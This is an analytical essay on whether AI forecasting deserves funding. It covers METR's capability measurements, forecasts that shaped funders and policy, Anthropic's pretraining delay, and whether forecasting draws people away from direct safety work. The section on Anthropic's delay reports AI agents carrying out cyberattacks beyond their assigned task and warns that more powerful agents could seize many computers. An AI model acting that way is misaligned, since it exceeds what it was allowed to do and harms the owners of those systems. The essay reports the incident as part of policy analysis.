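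Accuracy on ordinary questions does not guarantee accuracy on conditional ones. When the institute tested this about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cites conversations with experts who thought the systems had improved but were still worse than top superforecasters.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. An official might ask whether serious AI accidents are more likely if governments require safety tests. The correct answer could be yes even if the tests make accidents rarer, because governments are more likely to require tests after a run of accidents. To find out how the tests affect accidents, a forecaster has to hold the other circumstances fixed. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel to consider but feasible for an AI.

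Forecasts of a policy's effects are hard to check because nobody sees what would have happened under the other policy. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it forward many times, then compare the effect they observe with the effect an AI forecast. It is unknown how well success in the game will carry over to real policy.

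AI forecasters are still weak on questions about AI itself and, like human forecasters, have underestimated AI progress. Staff at the institute said that telling an AI to adopt the view of someone who expects fast progress does not fix this, because the AI raises all its estimates without working out what that view implies. A grantmaker who asks which safety strategy would reduce risk most may therefore get a fast, cheap answer based on the same underestimate.

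The case for paying people to forecast ordinary events is now weak. There is a better case for paying them to write questions, test conditional forecasts and find out why predictions about AI go wrong, but how much better depends on whether anyone uses the results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* suggests that working out how to use forecasts may now be a bigger challenge than making them accurate.

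### Harder measurements

Timeline models depend on measurements of current AI systems, which are becoming harder to make. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest results, and its full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Public models now succeed half the time on checkable tasks that take people up to 27 hours. Most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026), so METR has to keep producing longer ones.

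Longer tasks are expensive to test AI on because skilled people have to do them too. Suppose METR wants three people to attempt each of 100 tasks. If each attempt takes eight hours, the total is 2,400 hours, or a little over one working year. If each takes a working month of 160 hours, the total is 48,000 hours, or 24 working years. The length of task that AI can complete has recently been doubling about every four months. If METR kept the number of tasks and people the same, the cost of measurement would double at the same rate.

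Many important tasks also have no answer that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some of these from METR's November update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these need human judges, who add to the cost and may disagree.

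METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its usual tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that AI does substantially worse when people judge its work as a whole. Measuring the length of tasks that AI can complete 99% of the time would also require many more tasks. Such reliability could matter a lot to a company deciding whether to leave an AI unsupervised.

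The existing measurements have known weaknesses. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Rapid growth from three to 30 minutes is thus weaker evidence about later progress than it appears to be on a chart.

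ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how uncertainty about human task times affects the trend. METR treats its estimates of how long each task takes people as exact, although some tasks have only a few human attempts and some have no successful ones. Allowing for this uncertainty changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%. However, a plausible systematic error in the human times would make every task length too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. At one doubling every four months, that would move a forecast date by about five months.

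The choice of tasks has a similar effect. When METR changed its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (METR, 2026). Going from five-hour tasks to month-long ones takes five doublings, so the change brings the forecast date for month-long tasks forward by 100 days. An error of this size matters little in a forecast that covers decades, but it could matter to a team deciding whether it has time for an 18-month project.

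A larger uncertainty is how well benchmarks represent real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success also varied by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code. METR's figure of 27 hours is roughly nine times the length of the two-to-four-hour tasks, at a similar success rate. The two organisations studied different systems and measured success differently, which may explain some of the gap. If the whole gap is real, and ability at real work also doubles every four months, agents are about a year behind their benchmark results in everyday research. If that ability improves more slowly, as Naam argues, the delay is longer. Studying this gap could therefore improve a timeline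 more than further refining METR's chart.

Some of the best evidence is inside AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Publishing all the evidence would let more people check the estimate of acceleration, but would not make it precise. Cotra told Mother Jones that the debate most urgently needs much more and much better concrete evidence.

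A donor can buy thousands of AI-generated forecasts in an afternoon, but money alone may not quickly produce the measurements that would make forecasts about AI more accurate. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has struggled to hire enough researchers even after raising funds, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

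## Have forecasts changed what funders, companies and researchers do?

Defenders of AI forecasting often say that it already guides where the AI safety field sends its people and money. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Abramovitch claims that forecasting has not led to better decisions. One commenter replied that AGI timelines have influenced the field's priorities, but conceded that a few reports and expert opinions might have mattered far more than prediction markets. Another commenter asked why *AI 2027* and a report by Ajeya Cotra did not count.

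In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, Brundage asked for historical cases where plans changed and the evidence everyone already had was not enough to justify the change. A forecast meets this demanding standard only if it came before the decision, the people deciding used it, and they would have chosen differently without it.

### The biological anchors report

Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy when she circulated a draft of her report in September 2020. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI by comparing it with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up, or the computation that evolution needed to produce that brain. She then projected when that much computing power would become affordable, and estimated a better than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, with a median of around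 2050.

Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority four years earlier. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the organisation, wrote that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036). Cotra's much more detailed work supported a number the funder was already using, so it can't have caused the decision to start funding AI safety. It may have affected how much Open Philanthropy gave later, but that effect is hard to separate from the effect of ChatGPT, which convinced many people in 2022 that AI was advancing quickly.

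Brundage asked for a change of plan, and the public evidence suggests that Cotra's report mostly made Open Philanthropy more confident in the plan it had. The report may still have been worth paying for, because it could have come out differently. If Cotra had found only a 1% chance of transformative AI by 2036, Open Philanthropy might have moved a lot of money to other causes.

### Two contests to change a funder's mind

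A contest is a more direct test, because a funder states what it believes and pays people to change its mind. The Future Fund ran one in 2022, but FTX, the source of the fund's money, collapsed before the deadline for entries. The fund never reported whether any essay had persuaded it.

Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes. It asked how likely AGI was by 2043, and how likely AGI was to cause a catastrophe if it arrived by 2070. Entries could win by changing a judge's probabilities, clarifying a concept, or identifying what a disagreement depends on. The judges gave prizes to six essays in September. They did not endorse every argument in the essays, and said that a different panel could reasonably have picked other winners. They thought an essay could contribute to the debate without fully persuading anyone, and they did not announce any change in their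 own probabilities.

Most of the winning essays argued that AGI was further away, or less dangerous, than people in AI safety tended to think. One argued that interest rates would be much higher if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon. A funder that accepted these arguments would have had reason to spend less on AI safety, but Open Philanthropy more than doubled its commitments between 2024 and 2025. The essays may still have improved some of its grants, though nobody has shown that they did. The prizes cost about 0.13% of its 2024 commitments, so even a tiny improvement would have repaid them.

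### 80,000 Hours

The clearest public example of a forecast changing an organisation's plans comes from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In 2025 it announced that it would concentrate its new work on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, while keeping its existing advice on other problems online. One of its main reasons was that staff thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. They based this on growth in the inputs to AI, such as computing power, and on the speed of recent progress. They also thought that few people were working on the risks and that the chance to influence AGI would not last long.

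80,000 Hours itself documents the link, but it is less clear what it would have done without the forecast. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so shorter timelines changed how much of its effort went to AI but not its ranking. The success of chatbots might have led to the same change. But an organisation that believed AGI was 30 years off could have been just as impressed by chatbots and kept working on other problems, so 80,000 Hours probably needed at least a rough estimate of the date. It probably did not need a precise one, because its stated reason was that AGI by 2030 was plausible, which would be true with a median forecast of either 2029 or 2033.

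The decision affects many other people, because 80,000 Hours advises them on their careers. Individual researchers also say their plans depend on when AGI will arrive. One who replied to Brundage would scale up the best existing methods if AGI were five years away, look for new concepts if it were 10, and do more mentoring and community building if it were 20. The difference between five and 10 years matters a lot to this researcher, much more than the difference between 20 and 25. The researcher guessed that 25 to 50% of people in AI safety research would also find better timeline forecasts useful for choosing projects.

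That guess about what people would do with better timelines is little evidence of what they have done with existing ones. A commenter on Abramovitch's post had more direct experience, and reported that prediction markets had visibly influenced which projects people chose in two of the three offices where the commenter had spent a lot of time. This doesn't show that they chose better projects. *Enough about AI timelines* describes people who also acted on forecasts and ended up with worse projects than the ones they dropped.

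### A call for better benchmarks

The influence of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on one funder is at least partly documented. According to Rosenberg, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for better benchmarks partly because the tournament found that AI would soon outgrow most existing ones and that benchmark progress did not explain people's disagreements about AI's effects. People told the institute that the tournament had played a role in conceiving and launching the programme, and Open Philanthropy's public description of the programme cites the tournament.

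The funder might have done this anyway, since anyone following AI could see scores approaching the maximum on one test after another and would eventually have wanted harder ones. The finding about disagreements was less obvious and may have been more useful, because it gave the funder a reason to pay for tests of whether AI can complete long tasks in the real world, for example, rather than just harder versions of old exams.

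Rosenberg also says that the institute has done commissioned research to inform Coefficient Giving's grants, but he does not say which grants changed.

A commenter gave a more specific example from outside AI. Open Philanthropy funded research into how hard it would be to produce cultured meat at scale, and the commenter thought the pessimistic results had plausibly redirected millions of dollars. Funders had a better option, because campaigns to get hens out of cages already had a good record. Another commenter was less sure that the research had moved funders in the right direction. AI safety funders rarely have such a clear alternative, so a single forecast is less likely to redirect as much money.

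### *AI 2027* and its readers

*AI 2027* had an unusually large audience for a forecast. Almost a million people visited its website in the weeks after it came out in April 2025. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

*AI 2027* came with five appendices of supporting research and the code for its simulations. A critic who writes as titotal found several mistakes in the timeline model. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the authors thanked the critic, paid $500 for the corrections and disputed that the mistakes made the model bad. The main correction would have moved their median date for a superhuman coder back by about nine months. That would have mattered to somebody planning an 18-month project, but probably not to most of the million visitors, who came for the story. Lifland, one of the authors, thinks such work is valuable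 mainly for giving people new ways to think about AI, and much less for its specific numbers.

Vance is the scenario's most senior known reader, which makes him the best test of whether it changed policy. He mentioned having read it in an interview in May 2025. When the interviewer asked whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Two months later, the administration published an AI plan that promised to remove regulations slowing the industry down. Although Vance had taken the scenario seriously, the administration kept trying to win the race it warns about.

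American policy has since become more cautious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei welcomes a hotline with China for reporting incidents and a White House accord that supports placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. *AI 2027* may have helped by making such ideas familiar to officials. But AI improved greatly in the 18 months between the scenario and these measures, and officials had many other reasons to worry.

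The scenario did bring attention to its authors' explicit policy proposals. In July 2026 Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four others published *AI 2040*, which recommends delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. The plan would slow research, force companies to be more open, and spread power among more companies and countries. Axios published a preview, and Kokotajlo discussed the plan on a podcast from Lawfare, which covers law and national security. Few policy papers from a small non-profit get that much attention. If a government adopts part of the plan, the earlier forecast will deserve some of the credit because it made its authors well known.

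### Confidential advice

Much of the influence forecasters claim is confidential. Rosenberg says the Forecasting Research Institute has informed AI companies' scaling policies, which set out what safeguards a company needs as its models become more capable. He says it has also advised senior US national security officials, who became interested when its research suggested that AI might soon forecast as well as the best human forecasters. He can't share most of the details. The Swift Centre, the forecasting consultancy, says it has worked with leading AI companies and is advising a British minister's team on a central policy.

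The public evidence is mostly citations. The International AI Safety Report, the AI Index, several reports by the think tank RAND and major newspapers cite the institute's work. These citations show that people find the work credible, but they are weaker evidence of influence, because officials also cite research that supports what they had already decided to do.

One critic doubted that the institute's secret influence on scaling policies was real or good. The critic thought that the policies were poor, that companies ignored them when profits were at stake, and that the companies would have behaved much the same without the institute. If the institute's advice did have an effect, the critic thought it might have made the policies worse. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI at 1% or less, which the critic considered absurdly low, and a company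 that believed them might take fewer precautions.

The institute replied that its work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks and the safeguards against them. Superforecasters and specialists broadly agree on those risks, so the advice did not depend on the 1% figure. This answers much of the worry about harm, but it does not show whether any company acted differently as a result.

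The Swift Centre faced a different objection, that helping AI companies at all is probably harmful because it may help them move faster. Its representative could not give specifics about the work but suggested it was similar to testing models for dangerous behaviour. Another commenter pointed out that plenty of technical safety projects also involve working with AI companies. If the objection to helping AI companies is right, it also counts against much direct safety work.

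Donors can still give confidential advice some credit, as long as they discount it. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that some advice changed a decision and, if it did, a 70% chance that the change did good and a 30% chance that it did equal harm. The expected benefit is then 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.2, or a fifth of the value of a change that the donor knows happened and did good.

Even when advice has to stay secret, an evaluator could get better evidence by signing a confidentiality agreement and asking officials what they had planned before they saw the forecast. Rosenberg would like to see more thorough comparisons of forecasting with similar research, and has found most evaluations of think tanks disappointing. A researcher who commented on Abramovitch's post is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions. Unlike any of the cases so far, the trial could show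 what people would have done without a forecast.

### Anthropic's training delay

AI companies act on their own forecasts. Rosenberg notes that Amodei's prediction of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2027 shapes much of Anthropic's work and its dealings with policymakers. But Amodei was persuaded to slow down this year mostly by things that had already happened.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that two developments had convinced him of the need to pace AI development. One was how fast AI had advanced since the summer, as companies increasingly used it to build its successors. The other, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, was an incident in which AI agents carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their task. It involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei warned that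 within six to 12 months, more powerful agents could take over large numbers of computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. He also thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. These are forecasts, but Amodei runs an AI company and was reacting to what he saw.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of building a model. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

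The next day, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gave the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time this and two related measures would gain. The other two are waiting periods during which a company may not use a new model to help develop more capable ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

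| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks for a Superhuman AI Researcher, 4 weeks for Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months for the first milestone, 3.5–5 months for the second |

On these figures, only about 5 to 7% of the six weeks becomes a delay to dangerous AI. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Amodei agrees that this will make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He and Lifland may disagree partly because Amodei was describing Anthropic's position in a race, while Lifland was estimating when AI becomes dangerous. Lifland also thought the model slightly underestimated the delay.

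This forecast is more useful than most because it compares measures a company could take. It estimates that a two-week wait, applied throughout takeoff, would postpone dangerous AI by roughly five to seven times as much as a six-week training delay. Few people would have guessed that from the length of each measure. The numbers are still very uncertain because they are medians of wide distributions, and the 60–90-day estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. The group also wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so it is worth checking whether its assumptions make modest measures look weak.

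The estimate does not show that the delay was a mistake. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its alignment. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have already moved from capabilities work to safety and security, that more than 100 other employees are following, and that Anthropic has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Those changes could reduce the risk even if the delay does not change when dangerous AI arrives.

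Lifland's estimate came too late to influence the original decision, and by 5 December there was no public sign that Anthropic or any government had acted on it. Two decisions are still open. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if its security is not good enough by January. Legislators may have to choose the length of a waiting period, and Lifland recommends more than 90 days. If they chose a longer one and cited these estimates, that would be a much better documented success for forecasting than any of the earlier cases.

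### What happens if the dates pass

A forecast can also do harm. Abramovitch expected *AI 2027*'s boldest predictions to fail even if they had twice as long to come true, and thought AI safety advocates would then look like the boy who cried wolf. These predictions included that most people at the scenario's fictional AI company would be unable to contribute anything useful by June 2027, and that robots would have filled large parts of the ocean by early 2030. Abramovitch was willing to bet that robots would occupy less than 20% of the ocean by the end of 2032.

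Lifland was also worried, but very unsure how serious the damage would be. If the company's staff became redundant in 2030 instead of 2027, he thought many people would not hold it against the authors and some would still give them credit. Reviewers so far had mostly asked whether the world was moving towards the scenario, or whether the scenario had proved more accurate than their own expectations. The authors did get some criticism when Kokotajlo moved his dates later. On the oceans, Lifland put the chance of robots reaching 20% by the deadline at about a third.

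Events so far have supported Lifland's view on the first example. *AI 2027* came out 26 months before June 2027. If the world continues to move 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario, as Todd estimated, it will reach the scenario's June 2027 point between about September 2027 and May 2028. Doubling the 26 months would allow until August 2029. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project found that AI coding agents were improving faster than it had expected.

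The prediction about the oceans is much more open to criticism, because it requires construction at a speed no industry has come near. Readers may also remember it long after they have forgotten the dates for coding. The title is another problem, because a reader who knows only the name will reasonably think the authors predicted 2027, although the scenario was not any author's median forecast. A group that wants to protect its credibility could put its probabilities next to its most striking claims and choose a title without a year in it.

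### Reputation

Brundage worried about a milder form of embarrassment, that effective altruism might suffer if outsiders saw it spending a lot of effort on speculation about AGI and too little on concrete improvements. He thought this risk would grow as the easy gains from timeline research ran out, and that people without special forecasting skills would be the most open to criticism. He called this his weakest argument, meant only as a tie-breaker, because he thought the community should be willing to say strange things.

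Bensinger rejected it even as a tie-breaker, arguing that people who let such small risks influence them would too often hide their honest beliefs, which would slow intellectual progress and make them harder to trust. His argument seems right for someone who already has a view about timelines and is deciding whether to state it. Brundage's point is stronger for a funder deciding whether to pay for new work, because turning down a grant doesn't require anyone to conceal anything.

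Events since 2022 have also weakened Brundage's concern. He accepted then that good timeline work might improve the community's reputation, but he had not seen that happen much. *AI 2027* has since found readers in the White House. Whether any improvement in its authors' reputation lasts will depend on how its predictions turn out.

Several commenters on Abramovitch's post blamed prediction markets for encouraging gambling, and one said that the trading site Kalshi had in effect made sports betting legal in every US state. A forecaster at the Swift Centre was no longer confident that the markets did more good than harm, given the bankruptcies and domestic violence associated with gambling. Most of this harm comes from commercial sites, which would exist without donors. The harm still gives donors a reason to avoid investing in these sites and to pay forecasters directly when they want an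 answer.

### Speeding up AI

The most serious worry is that forecasting could bring dangerous AI closer. According to Brundage, many effective altruists around 2017 avoided discussing short timelines in public because they feared encouraging a race. By 2022 this attitude had changed, and he assumed for the sake of argument that the change was justified.

This could happen in two ways. A government that hears AGI is near may try to get it first, and Vance's answer about China shows how natural that reaction is. Studying what drives progress could also help AI companies, a danger that a commenter raised with Wentworth. The commenter thought companies would find such research easier to use than abstract alignment theory, and that strong evidence that a design worked would be a convincing advertisement for it.

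AI companies usually know more about what drives their progress than outside forecasters do. METR had to send researchers into Anthropic to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's work. A forecaster who extrapolates public benchmark scores is unlikely to teach these companies anything. The danger is greater when a forecaster discovers something the companies have missed. In that case, the forecaster can publish the predicted date and keep the reason private, though readers would have less evidence to judge the forecast by.

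Knowing what drives AI progress also helps people who want to slow it down. The AI Futures Project could estimate the effect of a waiting period only because its model describes how AI research speeds up further AI research. Extrapolating a trend would have produced a date, but not a comparison of a 14-day wait with a six-week delay in training.

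## Does forecasting take people away from technical and governance work?

Forecasting uses people's time as well as donors' money. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Abramovitch compares its supporters to blockchain enthusiasts, who have a tool they like and look for problems it might solve. He thinks people should start with a problem and then choose a tool that suits it.

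Abramovitch also calls forecasting a trap, because it is an enjoyable game that feels like work. Players bet on their beliefs, enjoy being right when others are wrong, and come away thinking they have improved how the world reasons. For example, someone who moves a market on an AI question from 57% to 53% can believe they spent the evening usefully. Abramovitch enjoys board games too, but does not tell himself that they do any good. He thinks forecasting, like group houses, persists among effective altruists as part of a culture that has little to do with impact.

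Forecasting can be both part of a culture and useful, so culture explains its persistence only if forecasting achieves little. Coefficient Giving's decision to close its Forecasting Fund is also slight evidence against this explanation, since a funder acting out of habit would probably have kept the fund open. Abramovitch welcomed the closure but expected the funder to make at least $5 million of forecasting grants in 2026 or 2027.

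The complaint that people start with forecasting tools and then look for problems to use them on is only partly right. One commenter starts with questions that need answers and posts them on Metaculus, but usually gets too few forecasts to learn anything because forecasters are busy elsewhere.

Abramovitch's guess that forecasting has absorbed thousands of person-years is probably too high if it counts only people around effective altruism. Even 2,000 person-years would mean 1,000 people spending 10 hours a week on forecasting for eight years. But many of the hours may have added little to the forecasts. A commenter who works on the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, said that averaging just five forecasts gives much of the benefit of a crowd. The platform's forecasters tend to be experts, though, and another commenter doubted that the crowd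 on a general site does as well.

### Prizes and pay

Emrik's *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?* raises a related worry about the Future Fund's 2022 contest. It argues that a research community works best when people who have thought carefully about how they can be most useful act on their conclusions. This matters especially in alignment, where no authority can reliably say which projects are worthwhile. If rewards are spread fairly evenly across tasks, researchers can follow their own judgment. A large prize for one narrow kind of task makes that harder, and may draw people away from looking for solutions.

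Emrik noted that a cheap, working solution to alignment would also have changed the fund's estimate of the risk, so in principle the contest rewarded direct work too. But a researcher was far more likely to finish an essay before the deadline than to solve alignment.

A contest can also use much more time than the funder pays for, because entrants who don't win aren't paid. If 200 people each spent two weeks on an entry, they would spend about eight working years in total. The amount of direct work displaced would depend on who entered. An economist writing about interest rates probably hasn't set aside an alignment project to enter, but a safety researcher may have.

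Ordinary pay can have the same effect. An advertisement on Handshake, a jobs site, offers forecasters with a proven record $140 to $245 an hour for 10 to 20 hours a week, partly to help compare AI forecasts with human ones. Even the lowest rate and shortest hours would pay about $70,000 over 50 weeks. That could tempt an independent safety researcher who lives on short grants, though it would leave more than half the week free.

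### When forecasting displaces direct work

An hour of forecasting costs an hour of direct work only if the forecaster could have done the direct work, would have done it, and would be hard to replace there. The loss is roughly:

Direct work lost = hours spent forecasting × probability that they would have gone to direct work × share of that work that nobody else would have done

The table applies this to three people, with invented figures for one year.

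| | Hours of forecasting | Chance they would have gone to direct work | Share nobody else would have done | Hours of direct work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time timeline modeller with safety experience | 2,000 | 60% | 80% | 960 |
| Full-time forecaster with no background in AI | 2,000 | 10% | 20% | 40 |
| Hobbyist | 250 | 5% | 50% | About 6 |

On these figures, the timeline modeller displaces as much direct work as about 150 hobbyists. If all of Abramovitch's person-years came from hobbyists like this one, 2,000 of those person-years would have displaced only 50 person-years of direct work. The number of people on prediction sites is therefore a poor measure of the direct work lost.

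Skill at AI safety work probably transfers to forecasting better than skill at forecasting transfers to safety work. In 2024 Lifland guessed that 30 to 60% of full-time AI safety staff could become superforecasters if they put in the time. But superforecasters earn the title mostly on short-term questions, often about geopolitics, and doing well on those does not show that they could design a good alignment experiment. Emrik also thought that creative effort builds less problem-solving skill when spent on forecasting than when spent on the problems themselves.

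*AI 2027* is a clear case of forecasting by people who could have done governance work instead, since several of them later wrote the policy plan *AI 2040*. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that he, Kokotajlo and Larsen worked on the scenario full-time. Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, and Larsen joined about nine months before publication. Including a part-time contributor, the scenario probably took three to four person-years.

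The scenario also brought people into AI safety. Lifland thinks many of them have a clearer picture of the danger than they would have got by another route, but this is his impression of his own project. If the scenario led four people to each spend a year on safety work they would not otherwise have done, it replaced the hours it used, though not the authors' experience.

Some forecasting takes very little time. Lifland estimates that organising the 2026 edition of his yearly survey took at most about two working weeks in total. The previous edition had 421 respondents, who could skip any question (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). If as many people each spent an hour on the new one, the total would be under 500 hours, or a quarter of a working year. Most of that time would come from people giving one hour each, which is too little to have gone into a research project.

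For hobbyists, how much technical and governance work is lost depends on what forecasting replaces. Lifland has said he was somewhat addicted to Metaculus and later Manifold, and spent more time on them than he would endorse on reflection. He added that they may mostly have replaced something worse, such as social media. A forecaster at the Swift Centre avoids unpaid forecasting because it can be a distraction, but also finds it good mental training. An alignment researcher who trades on Manifold in the evening may lose only leisure time, while one who checks it all day loses working hours. Prediction sites record the time of each trade, so they could measure how much trading happens during the working week.

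### Where forecasters go

Evidence about forecasters' careers consists mostly of individual cases. A defender of forecasting who replied to Abramovitch argued that it helps to find talented people, and gave three examples:

- **Joel Becker** was once the top-ranked trader on Manifold, then joined METR and worked on its studies of how much AI speeds up programmers.
- **Eli Lifland** went on to help write *AI 2027*.
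- **Peter Wildeford** started the research organisation Rethink Priorities and now works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

A lawyer added that getting involved with Epoch AI would have been impossible without being one of the best forecasters on Metaculus. The lawyer later co-wrote a report for Epoch on how fast robot production could grow. Someone objected that this was just using a forecasting record to get a job making forecasts, but the lawyer replied that the report was mostly research and data collection.

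These people might have succeeded anyway. Someone who could top the rankings on Manifold could probably have impressed METR in other ways, and a defender of forecasting has no reason to list the talented people who stayed on Manifold. One sceptic accepted that forecasting was a reasonable way to find talent but said that little of this had happened. Good forecasters also have options outside AI safety. Some have worked at hedge funds, and one fund, Bridgewater, pays for a contest on Metaculus and reportedly contacts the best entrants. If a forecaster would otherwise work in finance, a forecasting job doesn't take them away from safety work.

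A forecasting record may be most useful to people without connections. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, found that employers rely heavily on recommendations from people they trust, because hiring the wrong person can do serious harm. Someone who knows nobody in the field can still build a public record on Metaculus. Employers also told 80,000 Hours that applicants should publish their work (Barnes, 2025, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*). But accurate forecasts are only weak evidence that someone can choose a good research project or win support for a bill.

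Lifland's career is evidence for both sides. According to MATS's *Eli Lifland*, he worked on Elicit, an AI research assistant, and co-founded Sage, which makes forecasting tools, before joining the AI Futures Project. He has said he left judgmental forecasting because he was more excited about work that involves deep thinking and introduces new frameworks. This supports Abramovitch's view of tournaments, since a very successful forecaster decided his time was better spent elsewhere. But he moved to another kind of forecasting rather than to technical research.

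At least one person worked in governance before working in forecasting. The Swift Centre's representative in the comments on Abramovitch's post had been head of policy at ControlAI, a campaign group. Forecasting may have taken an experienced campaigner away from governance. However, this person was about to start advising an influential British decision-making committee, which many people would also call governance work.

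### What AI safety organisations lack

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said there were plenty of talented junior researchers but too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few others well, so organisations with money to spend still turn down promising applicants who would need a lot of help.

The number of junior researchers is still growing. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical research fellowships this year. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open jobs at eight AI safety organisations in June. Only about four of them (6%) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had senior titles. The count covered only publicly advertised jobs, but it is consistent with what employers told MATS.

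A new graduate who takes a forecasting job therefore probably takes little away from technical research, because many others want the research position they would have filled. An exceptional graduate might be a greater loss, since Zurek notes that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. The loss is greatest when experienced researchers forecast. For example, when Greenblatt spends a month on timelines, Redwood Research loses a month of work from the kind of researcher that other organisations struggle to hire. But his technical work may also make him a better forecaster, so giving the job to someone more junior could make the forecasts worse.

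Governance work often lacks people with experience of how government works. MATS reports that people learn this mainly by working in government, not by reading, though it interviewed fewer people about governance than about technical research. The 38 leaders in Barnes's survey also found it hard to hire people with policy experience, as well as chiefs of staff, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understand AI. They thought one to three years of policy experience was plenty, so a forecaster could become useful in governance fairly quickly, though not immediately. Some of a forecaster's existing knowledge would help, since Zurek lists forecasting AI development among the technical skills that are valuable in policy work.

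Research training competes for these people more than forecasting does. In August 2025 Chris Clay argued that the field's training programmes concentrate too much on research. Clay knew of more than 20 full-time fellowships, and only three were for people who did not want to be researchers. People who might be outstanding at advocacy or running an organisation therefore either try to become researchers or fail to get in. Someone who works on forecasting tools guessed in 2024 that the organisations effective altruists might fund in that area employed the equivalent of about 30 full-time staff. Even if all 30 had moved into governance, they would have been few compared with the thousands of people now training for research.

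One experienced hiring manager disagreed with Clay, arguing that a technical person can learn to manage people, but a manager without technical understanding may never be able to set good priorities. If so, some of the research training also produces future leaders.

Grantmaking is another possible job for good forecasters. Luke Muehlhauser (2026), who leads one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. He has hired several people straight from university who did well. When a strong candidate turns down an offer, the team often hires nobody instead, and the money stays unspent for the time being. If a forecasting job keeps even one such candidate from accepting, it could delay grants worth much more than that person's salary.

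But high forecasting scores would not be enough to get the job. Lifland expected superforecasters to be significantly worse than grantmakers at predicting how grants turn out. In the comments on Muehlhauser's post, Scott Alexander said he had stopped urging suitable friends to answer such appeals, because organisations plead for applicants and then reject thousands of very capable people.

Abramovitch doubted there was a shortage of grantmakers. He estimated that about 1,400 people worked in AI safety and 50 made grants, or 28 people for each grantmaker, and thought a grantmaker should be able to handle more. He suggested that some grantmakers should move into direct work. One of Muehlhauser's colleagues replied that much of the job is finding founders for projects that do not exist yet, so the number of people already in the field is a poor guide to how many grantmakers it needs.

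### How AI agents change which skills are scarce

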